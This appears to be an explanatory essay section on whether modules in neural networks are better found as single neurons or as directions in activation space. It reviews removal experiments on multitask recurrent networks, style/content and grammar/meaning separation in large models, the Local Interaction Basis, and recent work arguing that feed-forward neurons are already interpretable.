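Recurrent networks trained on many small tasks are good for testing whether modules can be directions. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained single networks on 20 tasks at once, such as comparing two stimuli or remembering one during a delay (*Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, 2019). The neurons formed clusters, each active in some of the tasks. The researchers then inactivated one cluster at a time and observed the effect (Simons Foundation, *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility*, 2019).

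Clusters formed when the activation function was softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is never negative, but not when it was tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. The two-neuron example suggests a reason. After the rotation, the second neuron has to carry a − b, which is negative whenever b is larger than a. A tanh neuron can represent negative values directly, but a softplus neuron would need a constant offset, so tanh networks can mix signals more easily.

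Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, proposed that tanh networks do have functional structure, but that it isn't aligned with single neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla tested this by removing directions. They define three levels of modularity, according to what an analyst may do to the activations before dividing them into parts:

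- At the unit level, the analyst may only sort the neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, the analyst may also rotate the activations.
- At the linear level, the analyst may also stretch them and use directions that aren't perpendicular, within a limit on how uneven the stretching is.

Each level includes the one before. The linear level helps when, for example, one neuron carries a + b and another carries only b. The directions of the two signals are 45 degrees apart, so a rotation can't give each its own axis, but a linear map can do so by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first to get a and keeping the second as b.

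### Finding the directions and removing them

Saha and colleagues trained networks with 256 hidden neurons on 11 of these tasks. For a pair of tasks, A and B, they then searched for a map as follows:

1. Record the hidden activations during both tasks.
2. Apply a map to them and divide the result into a block for A, a block for B and a remainder.
3. Train the map, together with a linear readout for each block, so that the first block is enough to produce the right output for A and the second for B.
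4. Run the original network on 500 new trials of each task. At every time step, apply the map, set one block to zero, convert the result back into neuron activations and let the network continue.

The fourth step tests for a double dissociation. The researchers summarize it as

index = (smaller of the two intended losses) − (larger of the two side effects)

The intended losses are the drop in accuracy on A when A's block is removed and the drop on B when B's block is removed. The side effects are the drops on the other task. If the result is negative, the index is 0. Because the formula uses the smaller intended loss and the larger side effect, one selective removal can't make up for an unselective one.

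The main comparison uses two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports the stronger of two stimuli. A neuron counts as specialized if the variance of its activity is more than three times as high in one task as in the other.

| | Tanh | Softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized neurons | 30% | 74% |
| Index, neurons sorted by variance | 0.00 | 0.59 |
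| Index, neurons sorted by training | 0.08 | – |
| Index, rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Index, linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In tanh networks, removing the neurons that seemed most specialized for one task harmed the other task at least as much. Rotating the activation space showed a clear double dissociation in the same networks. In softplus networks, whole neurons were already good modules, and rotation helped only moderately. A network that guessed would still be right on about a fifth of these trials, so the highest index one would expect is about 0.8.

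The linear map scored slightly below the rotation in softplus networks, even though every rotation is a linear map. The search evidently doesn't always find the best map, so these figures are closer to lower bounds on separability than exact measurements.

### The advantage of knowing the tasks

Graph clustering has to find parts without information about their functions. Here the researchers chose two tasks in advance and trained a map for them, with 65,536 adjustable numbers for 256 neurons. This may make separation much easier to find. Part of the comparison is still fair, because the procedure that learned to sort neurons in tanh networks had the same information about the tasks and reached only 0.08.

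The removals on new trials are a good answer to the worry that a flexible map can separate anything. Training only requires each block to contain enough information for its task. The index would be low if that information were also available elsewhere, because removing the block would then do little harm. It would also be low if both tasks relied on the same directions, because removing them would harm both.

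The index was low for tasks that share computation. When one task was to compare two stimuli and the other was the same comparison with a delay, the highest index under any setting of the linear map was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. The results were almost the same when the second task added a cue about which stimuli to attend to.

A second experiment tested the map on ten tanh networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. Sorting and rotation both gave an index near zero, however many directions each block had. The linear map reached an index of 0.28 with 15 directions per block. The table gives average accuracy in these networks.

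| Removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

The networks' index of 0.28 is roughly three-quarters of the maximum. Each decision has only two options, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time, and even a perfect separation would score only about 0.37. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01.

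The experiment also shows that information can be easy to read from a direction the network hardly needs, which is why removal is a necessary test. An older method finds one direction that best predicts the motion evidence and another that best predicts the colour evidence. These directions accounted for 77 and 76 percent of the variation in the evidence, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

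Some of the advantage remains, because Saha and colleagues kept the version of each map that did best on an approximation of the index during training, and their linear results for the 11-task networks are the best over all the settings they tried. This selection probably raised the scores somewhat, though the overlapping tasks still scored low. A bigger limitation is that the method separates only two named tasks at a time. Eleven tasks form 55 pairs, and Saha and colleagues tested three. The directions that separate a task from one partner may differ from those that separate it from another, so the method doesn't yet divide a whole network into parts. The last row of the table shows that the remainder also matters for both tasks, so even these small networks contain a good deal of shared machinery.

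### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to large image classifiers and language models, but without removing anything. For images, they rendered 800 photographs in 800 painting styles. They trained one block to give similar values to the same scene in different styles and the other to give similar values to different scenes in the same style.

They then looked up each test image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, sorting the units barely separated style from content, since the style block found only 1.1 times as many images in the same style as the content block did. The ratio was 7.2 after rotation and 16.1 after a linear map. The content block found more images with the same content than the style block did, by a factor of 1.02 with sorting, 2.6 with rotation and 5.3 with a linear map. Several other model families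 gave similar results, but the ratios for ResNets stayed below 1.3 even with a linear map.

For language, one block had to match sentences with the same meaning and the other sentences with the same grammatical structure. The score is the share of its own block's successes that the other block fails to match. It is 0 if the two blocks do equally well and 1 if the other block never succeeds. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first-choice scores were:

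| | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Units sorted | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The result for meaning is less surprising because paraphrases often share words. The matching sentences for grammar had few words in common, so that result is stronger. Controls with random labels again failed for images, so the maps depend on some real regularity.

However, these results rest on retrieval, which can't establish a double dissociation. Retrieval shows only that style and content can be read from different directions. Motion and colour could also be read from different directions, but removing those directions showed that the network barely relied on them. Stretching makes the problem worse, because a linear map can enlarge a faint difference until it determines which neighbours are nearest, while the model's next layer receives the difference at its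 original size. Some of the image maps stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content directions to test whether the model loses the ability to recognize objects but can still judge texture.

### A search without named tasks

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, had already looked for useful directions without naming any tasks. They wanted directions that interact with as few others as possible, so that a graph of them might fall into modules. Their method works backwards from the output:

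1. In each layer, find the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most over a dataset. Drop those that hardly vary and rescale the rest to vary equally.
2. Measure how small changes along each direction affect the next layer. Rotate to directions whose effects overlap as little as possible, and drop those with no effect.
3. Link directions in adjacent layers by how much one contributes to the other over the dataset.
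4. Take logarithms of the links and use the Leiden algorithm to find communities with a high Q.

Rescaling or rotating the neurons should leave this graph almost unchanged, which makes it a better basis for a modularity score than raw weights. The method worked fairly well on small networks. In perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, 25 links between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. A single direction per layer accounted for most of the network's ability to tell animals from vehicles. When the researchers set the activation along that direction to the right value for each image, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction to make this distinction.

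The communities were less reliable. In transformers trained on addition modulo 113, each frequency the network uses should form its own module. In the clearest of five networks, the communities mostly matched the frequencies after the researchers adjusted the resolution. The match was less clear in the other four.

On GPT-2 small, the method let Bushnaq and colleagues remove 80 to 95 percent of the links with only a moderate loss of performance, but plain principal components did almost as well. The remaining links were still dense, because even 5 percent of the possible links between two layers of 768 directions each is about 29,000. The method's directions were no easier to interpret than principal components, and the graphs showed no evidence of modularity.

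The researchers suspect superposition, because their method allows no more directions than a layer has dimensions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The method also uses one fixed set of directions for all texts, so it could miss parts that are separate only in certain contexts. The result counts against this particular basis more than against modules in language models generally.

### The case for neurons

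Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Retraining the image classifier that had contained the cat-and-car neuron, using a better architecture but the same size and data, made at least 99 percent of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far the audit goes into weak activations.

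*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

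Arora and colleagues also found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with learned features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

How sparse a model's activity looks depends on whether one counts the share of neurons it needs or their number. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92 percent of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, though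 a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 38 to 22 percent.

Interpretable neurons also don't guarantee a modular graph. The "John" neuron has one clear effect, yet it would link neurons about passwords with neurons about the Bible. If the two poles of a neuron have different functions, a graph that ignores signs merges them into one node. Giving each pole its own node would be a simple improvement.

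The evidence for neurons and the evidence for directions mostly concern different parts of a model, so they conflict less than they seem to. The units that Saha and colleagues could not sort in language models came from the next-to-last layer's output, which is normally the residual stream, where no activation function singles out the axes. The evidence for neurons concerns the feed-forward parts, where an activation function does single out the axes. Han and colleagues used whole feed-forward neurons in their double dissociation between language and formal reasoning. If the average loss on other domains is taken as the side effect, their losses would give an index of about 0.17 from removing the signals of only one neuron in a thousand. Whole neurons may therefore be adequate units inside the feed-forward parts, while a search for modules in the residual stream should begin with directions.
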